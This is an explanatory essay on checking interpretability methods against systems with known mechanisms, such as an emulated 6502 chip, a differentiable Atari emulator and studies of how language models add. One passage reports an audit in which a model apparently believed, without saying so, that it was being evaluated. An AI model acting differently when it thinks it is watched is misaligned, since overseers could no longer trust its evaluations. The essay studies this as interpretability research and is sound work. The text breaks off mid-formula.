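# Legacy software and other systems with known mechanisms as tests of interpretability methods

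## How interpretability methods work and why their results are hard to check

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output. People design the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps that the trained network carries out. Training produces those steps as millions or billions of numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits the reverse engineering of a network into three stages: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right. Testing is the weak point because most trained networks have no ground truth (a correct answer known independently of the method being tested).

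Addition is a useful example because the task is simple. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models add two numbers below 100. They focused on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that gets 80.5% of those sums right. They found that GPT-J stores each number as a point on a kind of helix, built from a straight line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. (On the period-10 circle, 7, 17 and 27 share a position.) On their account, the model combines the positions of the two numbers, much as one turns the hand of a clock, and reads the answer off the resulting position. To test this, they took a number from one sum and inserted the internal state their formula predicts for it while the model worked on a different sum. The score of the first sum's answer rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the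 model's real state for that number.

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had examined GPT-J and three other models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a quite different conclusion. They describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each fire on a simple pattern and make the answers that fit it slightly more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, others respond to different patterns, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer. This account also had experimental support. In Llama3-8B, their main subject, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance with everything else blanked out.

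Some of this disagreement may be about vocabulary. A neuron that fires whenever a sum ends in 5 can be described as a heuristic or as part of the period-10 circle. But whether GPT-J follows one procedure or many unrelated rules is more than a question of vocabulary, and there is no source code to check. Newer work has proposed other mechanisms without settling the question. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found two parallel paths in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92 while the other works out that it ends in 5. Asking the model does not help, because its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is not what the researchers found inside it.

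### The parts of a transformer

All of these models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, word fragments or numbers; GPT-J has a single token for every integer up to 361. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, 4,096 of them in GPT-J, called the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to the stream:

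new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

An attention layer moves information between token positions through several heads (16 in GPT-J). Each head assigns weights to the positions up to the current one and copies information from those with the highest weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron compares the stream with a fixed pattern and adds a second fixed list of numbers back to the stream, scaled by how well the pattern matches. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. According to Nikankin and colleagues, when the prompt is "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, and the middle and late MLPs there raise the logit of 158.

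The weights are numbers the model learns in training, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are numbers the model computes for each input, including the residual stream and the output of every neuron. A researcher with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, but explaining what they do is hard.

### What each method can establish

Ablation, which neuroscientists call lesioning, is the crudest method. Researchers remove or blank out part of a network and see what changes. They often replace the part's activation with its average over many prompts, because setting it to zero can put the network in a state it never normally enters. If performance collapses, the network depended on that part, but researchers still don't know what the part was doing.

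Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, is more specific. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "21 + 17 =", stored its activations, then ran it on "226 − 68 =" and swapped in one stored activation at a time. If a swap makes the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the swapped component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and later components use it.

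GPT-J has over 400,000 MLP neurons, too many for Kantamneni and Tegmark to patch one by one, so they estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. This is a form of attribution, a family of methods that score each input or internal part by its contribution to the output. For images and game screens, the scores are usually shown as a heat map. The gradient estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in activation, which it often doesn't. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, therefore used it only to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, which they then patched. Even an exact score shows only how much a part contributes, not what it represents. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a simple network in which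 a standard attribution method cannot distinguish two internal representations that play different causal roles.

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to read the answer to a sum at every layer and position of Llama3-8B, and could read it only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues built a network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect.

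A circuit is a larger claim, that a particular subset of parts and connections carries out a behaviour. The usual test is faithfulness, how closely the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full network. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

(score with only the circuit intact − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Their 96% is a figure of this kind. It is good evidence that they found the right parts, and much weaker evidence for what they think the parts do, because the formula never mentions heuristics.

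All of these methods require dividing the network into units, and single neurons often make poor units because one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that the network computes in terms of these directions, but the training only rewards reconstructing the activation from a few of them. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE with 30 million features to draw graphs of how features influence one another. They treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention, and report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

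Some newer methods give explanations in plain English, which makes them easier to read but also easier to believe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into a short text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. The researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth for this. They checked it indirectly, by showing that such texts appeared more often for test transcripts than for real traffic. This is reasonable support for the general pattern but not for any single sentence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared correct accounts of an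 activation with several kinds of alternatives. The correct account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% against fluent alternatives that falsified one, two or four of its claims, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Function, variables and steps

"How the network does it" can refer to its input-output function, its internal variables, or its steps. The input-output function maps each input to an answer. Describing the internal variables means saying which quantities the network represents along the way and where it stores them. The steps are the operations that produce one variable from others.

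Knowing what function a system computes reveals very little about the variables and steps it uses. A pocket calculator and GPT-J both add. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms fit any one function, since one can always pad an algorithm with useless extra structure. Researchers also often identify a system's variables without identifying its steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark have strong evidence that GPT-J builds a helix for the sum out of the helices for the two numbers. They suspect it uses the identity cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate that computation in the model, and they list this first among the limits of their understanding.

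A correct finding about variables can even suggest the wrong steps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition: August is 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The model also represents the months as points on a circle, which suggests that it moves six places round the circle, but it does not use the circle to add. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from month questions into plain sums, it produced numbers such as 14. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the right sum came out in 63% of the swaps.

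### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the most developed proposal for stating precisely what it means for a network to "really compute" a given variable. Geiger and colleagues introduce it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result, and then adds z. The simple model of this hypothesis has an intermediate variable, S = x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the model outputs 6. Replacing S with 9, its value on the input (4, 5, 6), changes the model's output to 9 + 3 = 12.

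The test does the same thing to the network. It runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the activations at the place that supposedly holds x + y, and puts them in that place during a run on (1, 2, 3). If the place holds only x + y, the output should be 12. An output of 15 would suggest that the place also carries z, and an output of 6 that it carries nothing the network uses. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the network and the simple model give the same output for every pair, both when x + y is swapped and when z is swapped, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing a variable in the simple model has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general theory, which covers ablation as well as swaps.

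Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it added three numbers perfectly, and then measured how often the swaps gave the predicted result. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the model had the full sum. In between, the hypothesis that the model adds x and y first, then z, did better than the other two orders but was only partly accurate. Only the hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers at once scored perfectly at every layer. That hypothesis is almost trivial, because it predicts only that swapping in everything relevant about another input gives that input's answer. A high score on such a test therefore means little until one knows how much the hypothesis rules out.

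### Systems with a known mechanism

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. One such check is to try the method on a testbed, a system whose mechanism is already known, and compare the method's explanation with that mechanism.

Old software is one source of testbeds. An emulator is a program that reproduces another machine's behaviour so that it can run that machine's original programs. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 game console as an emulator, following an earlier study that tried neuroscience methods on the closely related 6502 microprocessor. An emulator provides the function and every step, down to the single instruction, but it doesn't identify the variables. Nothing in the machine code labels a byte of memory as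 the position of the ball, so somebody has to work that out.

To make a compiled transformer, a person writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler such as Tracr then computes the weights directly from the program, without training. The model's function, variables and steps are therefore known in advance, but its weights may look quite unlike the ones training produces.

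Planted-circuit networks fall between these and ordinary models. The designer picks a circuit and trains a network to implement it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the basic technique, which makes the swap test above part of training, so the network must give the right output after swaps as well as on ordinary inputs. InterpBench is a collection of networks trained in a similar way. The designer knows which part should hold which variable, but training determines how each part does its computation, so the designer knows less about the steps.

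Most of these systems are also deterministic. The emulator that Maier and colleagues used as their reference gives the same result every time for the same game, joystick actions and random seed. A researcher can therefore replay a run exactly, flip one bit, and attribute every later difference to that bit, without averaging over noisy trials as in work on brains. A researcher can also damage every part in turn. The Atari's main memory is 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits, so flipping each bit once at a given moment of a game takes 1,024 runs. Single lesions miss cases where one part can stand in for another, but a fast emulator can feasibly test all 523,776 possible pairs.

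With random sampling switched off, a language model is about as repeatable as an emulator. Geiger and colleagues describe neural networks as closed, controlled systems in which every internal state can be observed and manipulated. An experimenter can disable parts of GPT-J as cleanly as parts of an emulated Atari, but only the Atari has a known mechanism against which to check the results.

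## Neuroscience methods applied to an emulated microprocessor

The idea of testing a research method on a machine that people already understand comes from biology. A high-school mathematics teacher once advised Yuri Lazebnik, later a cell biologist, to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik (2002) followed this advice in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, where he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio of about a hundred parts. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher would find a wire whose removal stops the music. Rival laboratories would each announce an essential component, and argue until somebody noticed a switch that selects between the two. Once the biologists had catalogued every part and the effect of removing it, they could replace a burnt-out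 component. They probably couldn't fix a radio that was out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks normal and is connected correctly. An engineer could, which Lazebnik attributed to the formal, quantitative language that engineers have for circuits.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story about a computer. One researcher puts an EEG cap on the motherboard, another photographs the heat the parts give off, and a third collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and works out that the video card is necessary for video. They publish a great deal but never learn how the computer computes. Both stories are thought experiments, and real methods might do better. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this by applying neuroscience methods to an emulated microprocessor.

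### The chip, the games and the standard

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari 2600. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. Each transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. The simulation reproduces these transistors and the voltage on every wire, whereas most emulators, including the Atari emulator of Maier, Bayer and Krauss, reproduce only the processor's instructions. It ran at 1,000 clock cycles per second, roughly a thousandth of the real chip's speed, and was accurate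 enough to run commercial games.

Three of those games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, served as the chip's "behaviours". The chip started each game and ran it for ten seconds without a player, because the simulator was too slow and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware for the joystick.

Jonas and Kording's standard for understanding the chip was the account that computer science undergraduates learn. The processor reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. Some instructions make the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers, which each store one byte, and a later instruction may save the result to memory. Then the cycle repeats. Each part can also be explained in terms of smaller parts. The arithmetic unit contains a byte-wide adder, which is made of one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates,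 and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods of neuroscience would at least lead towards this hierarchy.

The standard covers the processor but not the games. Someone who fully met it would know how the 6502 executes any instruction but not how Space Invaders moves its aliens, because that information is in the game's code.

### Wiring and lesions

Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping the wiring of brains, and for this chip the map was complete. Jonas and Kording took their algorithm for discovering cell types, which groups units with similar connections, and applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. The groups made some sense. One contained the transistors that hold a stored value from one clock tick to the next, two contained mostly inverters (gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse), and one controlled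 the traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires. But Jonas and Kording could describe the groups in these terms only because they had the chip's design. The chip also has only one physical type of transistor, so these "cell types" describe positions in a circuit. The wiring map was still the most useful dataset in the study, since the whole simulation depends on it. Yet the simulation reproduces the chip's behaviour perfectly without explaining it, which counts somewhat against the view that recreating a system means understanding it.

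Next they damaged every transistor in turn and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

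On the chip, 186 transistors are each essential to only one of the three games. In a brain, a region whose loss abolishes one ability and spares the others is a classic candidate for the seat of that ability. By the same reasoning, the chip has Donkey Kong transistors, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit of a sum to the fifth, as in 9 + 9. If Donkey Kong does such a sum before its first frame and the other two games don't, damage to the transistor stops only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor does the same job in every program. A fourth game could easily need the same carry in its first moments, and the transistor would then no longer be specific to Donkey Kong. The lesion result correctly identifies which of these three games need the transistor, but it doesn't describe what the transistor does.

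The effect of a lesion also depends on the kind of damage. The paper describes the lesions as removing transistors, but the procedure forced each transistor's input high, which kept the switch on. A stuck switch can do harm that a missing one wouldn't, for instance by permanently joining two wires that the chip has to keep apart. Some of the fatal lesions may therefore reflect the effects of the stuck switch more than the transistor's normal function. Setting a neural network's activation to zero raises the same concern.

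### Recordings of activity

In the remaining analyses, Jonas and Kording only observed the chip. They counted each change of a transistor from off to on as a "spike" to make the chip's activity resemble that of neurons.

Neuroscientists often characterise a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against some feature of the outside world. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's spike rate during Space Invaders against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak like those in vision textbooks. They display five of the strongly tuned transistors, and according to the chip's design, none of the five has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arises because the picture and the chip's workload both change as the game passes through different stages. Like a probe, a tuning curve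 may reveal information that the system doesn't use.

They then looked at 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs had almost no correlation, yet assuming that the transistors switch independently gave badly wrong predictions of how often many of them would switch at the same moment. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation, and neuroscientists have hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip produces this pattern with simple switches and fixed wiring, so one can't learn much from the pattern about the kind of interaction that causes it.

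Brain scanners and many electrodes record the combined activity of groups of neighbouring cells. To imitate these recordings, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching in several regions of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong. The averages looked much like brain signals. Their power fell with frequency in roughly the pattern that researchers often take as a sign that a brain is near a critical point between order and disorder, and each region had its own rhythms. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's repetitive activity, and it does not use them to pass information between regions. Jonas and Kording admit that they had expected much sharper peaks. This is one of the paper's more useful results because it shows that people who know a system thoroughly can still misjudge its summary statistics.

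From the regional averages they also estimated which parts of the chip influence which others, using Granger causality. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if the past of X and Y together predicts Y better than the past of Y alone. Some of the resulting links agree with the design and some do not. (The accumulator is the register that receives the results of arithmetic, and the status bits record facts such as whether the last result was zero.)

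| Inferred from the recordings | According to the chip's design |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Right |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Right |
| The decoder influences the registers | Right: its signals switch them on and off |
| The two parts of the decoder influence each other (Donkey Kong) | Wrong: they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong: it does |

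These results don't give an error rate, because five regions allow 20 directed links per game and the paper comments on only a handful. Even the last verdict is somewhat uncertain, because Pitfall may have made little use of the route from the accumulator to the registers during the period analysed, though the route certainly exists. The wiring is the same in all three games, so any link that appears in one game but not another depends on the program as well as the chip.

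The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a large table of activity X, with transistors down the side and time along the top, as a product of two much smaller tables:

X ≈ W × H

W gives how strongly each transistor belongs to each of a few components, H gives each component's activity over time, and all the entries are zero or positive. Jonas and Kording used six components because six gave the most interpretable results. They then compared each component with 25 signals whose purpose they knew from the chip's design. One component followed the clock, another the same clock half a cycle out of step, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

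These matches are real discoveries, since the 6502 does run on a two-phase clock, but they are among the least surprising facts one could learn about a processor and explain almost nothing about how it processes information. Without the list of 25 signals, the six components would have had no labels. Anyone who decomposes a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder has to find labels without such a list.

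None of the analyses found an adder, a register or the instruction cycle, and Jonas and Kording conclude that the results fall well short of a satisfying understanding. That conclusion is hard to dispute, but the test is loose. They define success by example and don't score the methods, so a reader can't tell how close each one came to succeeding. They also didn't include a method that they expected to succeed, which would have shown how difficult the task is. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats the radio essay and the microprocessor study as evidence that neuroscience needs a formal definition of its goal.

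### Objections and replies

The study divided neuroscientists even before its formal publication. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported in 2016 that some of the audience at an MIT workshop loved it, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their response to the same situation, they have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and they evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Sejnowski also pointed out that a processor runs whatever software it receives, whereas a brain's software and hardware are the same thing, and learning keeps changing it.

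Jonas and Kording reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It is also small and free of noise, and an experimenter can reach every part of it. Lazebnik had already argued that an approach that works poorly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. This seems right for noise and size.

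The comparison with brains and trained neural networks works less well for software. The 6502 stores nothing about Donkey Kong, so no method could have found a transistor specific to that game. A brain or a trained neural network stores its skills in its own connections, so it could have a part that serves a single task. The 186 transistors show that a lesion can have a selective effect even when no part is specialised, but not how often this happens in systems that might have specialised parts.

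Chips and brains also respond differently to damage. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, notes that chips tend either to run or to crash, while damage to a brain usually changes behaviour by degrees. He describes an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of movement-related neurons in zebrafish larvae. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously. Another, in an area that researchers thought important for swimming, made them swim more often. Changes like these carry more information than a blank screen does, and Jonas and Kording's measure was especially coarse because it recorded only whether the first frame appeared. But brains also rewire themselves after damage, which Jonas called the biggest problem for lesion studies in complex animals in a public question-and-answer session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017). The chip does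 not rewire itself, so in this respect it was the fairer test.

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij make a more philosophical criticism in *Modern Alchemy*, where they list Jonas and Kording among many researchers who treat the study of the brain as reverse engineering. They contrast European potters' attempts to copy Chinese porcelain with the cloning of IBM's System/360 computers by the Soviet Union and its allies. The potters could check their progress by comparing properties, since a material that matches porcelain in every relevant property is porcelain. The cloned computers, however, ran IBM's software on quite different internal designs. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence for similar internals in a computer, and similar-looking internals are weak evidence for the same computation. The chip's brain-like rhythms illustrate the second point. Guest and colleagues also deny that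 reverse engineering of either kind can make sense of things nobody engineered. If they are right, a method's success on the 6502 would be little evidence that it works on the brain. A failure on the 6502 would still count against a method whose users claim that it works on any information-processing system.

Jonas and Kording concede some of the criticisms of their experimental design. They simulated little more than the start of each game, so their data may have missed whole areas of the chip's activity. Each game also mixes many computations. They suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step, which simple custom programs could have made it do. They left such programs out because experimenters can't make an animal do just one computation. That is reasonable for a paper about neuroscience, but people who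 study language models can write prompts that ask for a single calculation, as Nikankin and colleagues did.

Another objection is that the paper used the methods badly. Jonas said in the question-and-answer session that one response was that the paper merely showed he was a bad experimentalist. Others accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used themselves. The paper calls its own use of the methods naive, describes them as classics that graduate students learn, and leaves open that newer methods might do better.

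Jonas and Kording also never intervened in the chip's activity, apart from the lesions. Benster sketches what they could have tried. Varying the voltages on one transistor and watching the output would soon show that it is a switch. Doing the same with a handful of connected transistors would reveal the logic gates, and setting the inputs of a larger group to chosen values would show that it is an adder. Combined with the wiring map, these results might well lead to the engineer's hierarchy. Activation patching is an intervention of this kind, so the failures on the 6502 are not evidence against it. Benster's plan requires knowing which transistors to group together, a difficulty he acknowledges for brains. Similarly, Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the 6502 study failed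 mainly because it lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which computations, even though it had all the data anyone could want.

### Damaging more than one part at a time

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) later examined the practice of damaging a single part at a time in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They wanted a system small enough to damage thoroughly, so they used an evolutionary algorithm to grow a network that plays Space Invaders. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections, receives a compressed version of the screen, and chooses among six actions. Its average score is 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

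They first silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time, and the results were inconsistent. The most damaging cut was to the connection from one output neuron back to itself. But silencing that neuron, which removes this connection and the neuron's ten others, did no harm.

The neuron represents "no action". One of the network's inputs excites it, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, the neuron becomes overactive, and the player stops acting and gets shot. If that input is removed too, the neuron does not become overactive.

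| Exciting input | Loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays normally |
| Intact | Cut | Freezes |
| Cut | Intact | Plays normally |
| Cut | Cut | Plays normally |

Neurologists call this pattern the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in the 1960s in which a second lesion repaired the damage done by the first. The brain evolved a loop to cancel the excitatory input, whereas an engineer would have left that input out.

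To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Start with everything cut, restore the parts one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when part *i* comes back. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that change over all possible orders:

γᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

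Here n is the number of parts, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of parts already restored when *i* is restored, and v is the score. The table above gives a small example, with normal play scored as 1 and freezing as 0. Restoring the loop first changes nothing (1 to 1), and restoring it after the input raises the score from 0 to 1, so the loop's value is +½. Restoring the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and restoring it after the loop changes nothing, so the input's value is −½. Single lesions would have given the loop full credit and shown no effect for the input.

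The full network gave the same result. The "no action" neuron, which had looked irrelevant, ranked as the most important, and the exciting input received a large negative value. Fakhar and Hilgetag tested all single lesions but could only sample the combinations, because the 51 connections alone allow about two quadrillion. They sampled around 70,000.

They also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations among the neurons' activities. The lesions that disturbed them most also tended to hurt the score most, so the two measures gave similar rankings of the neurons. Neither measure tracked the Shapley values. Researchers often rely on agreement between methods when they lack ground truth, and here it would have increased confidence in a ranking that missed a key neuron.

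It is less clear than Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest that the Shapley ranking is the *true* one. The exciting input does no harm in the intact network, and its negative value comes entirely from networks with other damage. That value helps show how parts interact but is somewhat misleading about what matters in normal play. The evolved network also had no mechanism known in advance, and the explanation in terms of the loop came from inspecting its activity afterwards. As Fakhar and Hilgetag say, a Shapley value shows how much a part contributes, not what it computes. Applied to the 6502, the method could reveal which of the 1,565 "harmless" transistors can be removed only because others take over their function, but it wouldn't find the adder.

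Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, tested four methods for inferring which brain areas a function depends on, using invented functions for which they knew the answer. They used data on real damage to 41 brain areas in 581 stroke patients, and defined each function to depend on only one or two of those areas. They calculated each patient's performance from the damage to the chosen areas, then used each method to infer which areas those were. Two methods consider one area at a time. One correlates damage with performance, and the other compares patients with and without damage to the area. The other two methods consider all the areas together. One measures how much worse a trained model predicts performance without data on a given area, and the other estimates Shapley values. The table shows the percentage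 of areas that each method classified correctly as relevant or irrelevant.

| Invented function | Correlation | Group comparison | Prediction | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, works or fails | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, declines with damage | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| Two areas, either one is enough | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Two areas, average of their health | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |
| Two areas, product of their health | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |

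The one-at-a-time methods fail because strokes follow blood vessels, so they often damage irrelevant areas along with relevant ones. In the simplest case, the group comparison always found the right area but also flagged about 21 of the 40 wrong ones. Correcting for total damage raised its accuracy from 48% to 71%.

The other two methods do much better, but their accuracy drops in the last two rows. It is 52% and 64% for two areas whose contributions simply add up, which is an ordinary arrangement. For one such pair, which earlier research had linked to spatial neglect (a failure to notice one side of space), it is 26% and 33%, about the level of the simpler methods. But this measure counts even a tiny contribution from a wrong area as an error. In the same two rows, the prediction and Shapley methods assigned only 8% to 19% of the total contribution to wrong areas, compared with 87% to 89%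 for the simpler methods.

Noise also made the Shapley method less accurate. When Zavaglia and colleagues made the link between damage and performance partly random in the case where either area is enough, the share that the method misplaced rose from 12% to 23%, and to 53% at the highest noise level. They also trained the prediction and Shapley methods on two or three versions of the data and kept whichever results were more accurate. A doctor with a real patient has no ground truth for making that choice, so the comparison probably makes these two methods look somewhat better than they are.

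## Gradient-based explanations of an emulated game console

Jonas and Kording observed their chip and damaged it, but they did not compute gradients, which many methods for explaining neural networks depend on. Gradients would have been useless to them. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but the bits in a digital circuit like the one that Jonas's code, *Sim2600*, simulates can only be 0 or 1.

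Suppose a program turns a pixel white once a counter reaches 100, and the counter is at 60. Raising it to 60.001 doesn't change the pixel, so the derivative is zero. At exactly 100 the pixel jumps from black to white, and the derivative is undefined. Neither result shows that the counter controls the pixel. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, comparing numbers and looking up an item by its position among the operations with this problem, and processors compare and look things up constantly. According to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), the same problem had already led researchers to replace hard-threshold artificial neurons with smooth ones.

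A testbed should be able to test the methods people use on neural networks, and many of those need gradients. In June 2026 Maier and colleagues therefore published a rebuilt console that computes exactly what an existing emulator computes and also supplies gradients. One could avoid gradients by changing each input in turn and rerunning the program. Bengio and colleagues point out that with N inputs this takes N times as much compute as calculating all the gradients in one backward pass, which is still feasible for a memory as small as the Atari's.

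### The console and its two copies

The Atari 2600, also called the VCS, has three main chips. The 6507 processor, a cheaper version of the 6502, runs the program on the game cartridge. The cartridge is read-only memory (ROM), and larger games swap 4-kilobyte pages in and out because the processor can address so little memory at once. A second chip holds the 128 bytes of working memory (RAM), a timer and the joystick port.

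The third chip draws the picture without a frame buffer (a memory that holds a whole image). It has registers for the colours, shapes and positions of a few objects, and the program has to rewrite them while the television's beam sweeps down the screen. A pixel therefore depends on what a register contained at one particular moment, and the same register may help to draw something else a few lines further down. The program sets the horizontal position of a moving object, or sprite, by timing a write to a special register rather than by storing a column number.

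Maier and colleagues built two versions of the emulated console, Jutari in the language Julia and Jaxtari in JAX, a Python library that automatically computes derivatives of programs. Coding agents wrote large parts of both, in about 137 hours of active work. The researchers compared both with Xitari, the emulator DeepMind released with DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari games from the screen. On all 64 games, both matched Xitari's RAM byte for byte and its screen pixel for pixel.

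They compared the RAM for 30 frames (about half a second of play) without joystick input, and the screen for 60 frames (about one second) with a fixed sequence of actions. The console goes through more than a million clock cycles in 60 frames, so this is good evidence that the ports execute instructions and draw correctly, but it doesn't cover later levels or rare events. They also compared the processor's state with Xitari's after each instruction, and the two ports with each other.

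### How the gradients get through

Both ports have a hard mode, which is an ordinary emulator, and a soft mode, which rewrites some operations so that they have derivatives. The simplest of these is a memory read. If r is the list of bytes in memory and a is the address, then

read(r, a) = Σᵢ [i = a] × rᵢ = rₐ

where [i = a] is 1 at the chosen address and 0 everywhere else. Such a list of zeros with a single 1 is called a one-hot vector, and the sum is its dot product with the memory.

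Take a memory of four bytes, (12, 7, 200, 45), with addresses 0 to 3, and read address 2. The one-hot vector is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the value is

0 × 12 + 0 × 7 + 1 × 200 + 0 × 45 = 200

The gradient with respect to the memory is (0, 0, 1, 0). Raising the third byte by 1 raises the result by 1, and changing the other bytes has no effect. This derivative is exact, and it can help to show which cartridge byte explains a given pixel. But the read still has no derivative with respect to the *address*, because moving from address 2 to address 3 changes the result from 200 to 45 with nothing in between.

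The second formula concerns the choice of instruction. Each of the 256 possible instruction codes k gets a score ℓₖ, and a softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wₖ = e^(ℓₖ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ/T)

result = Σₖ wₖ × Vₖ

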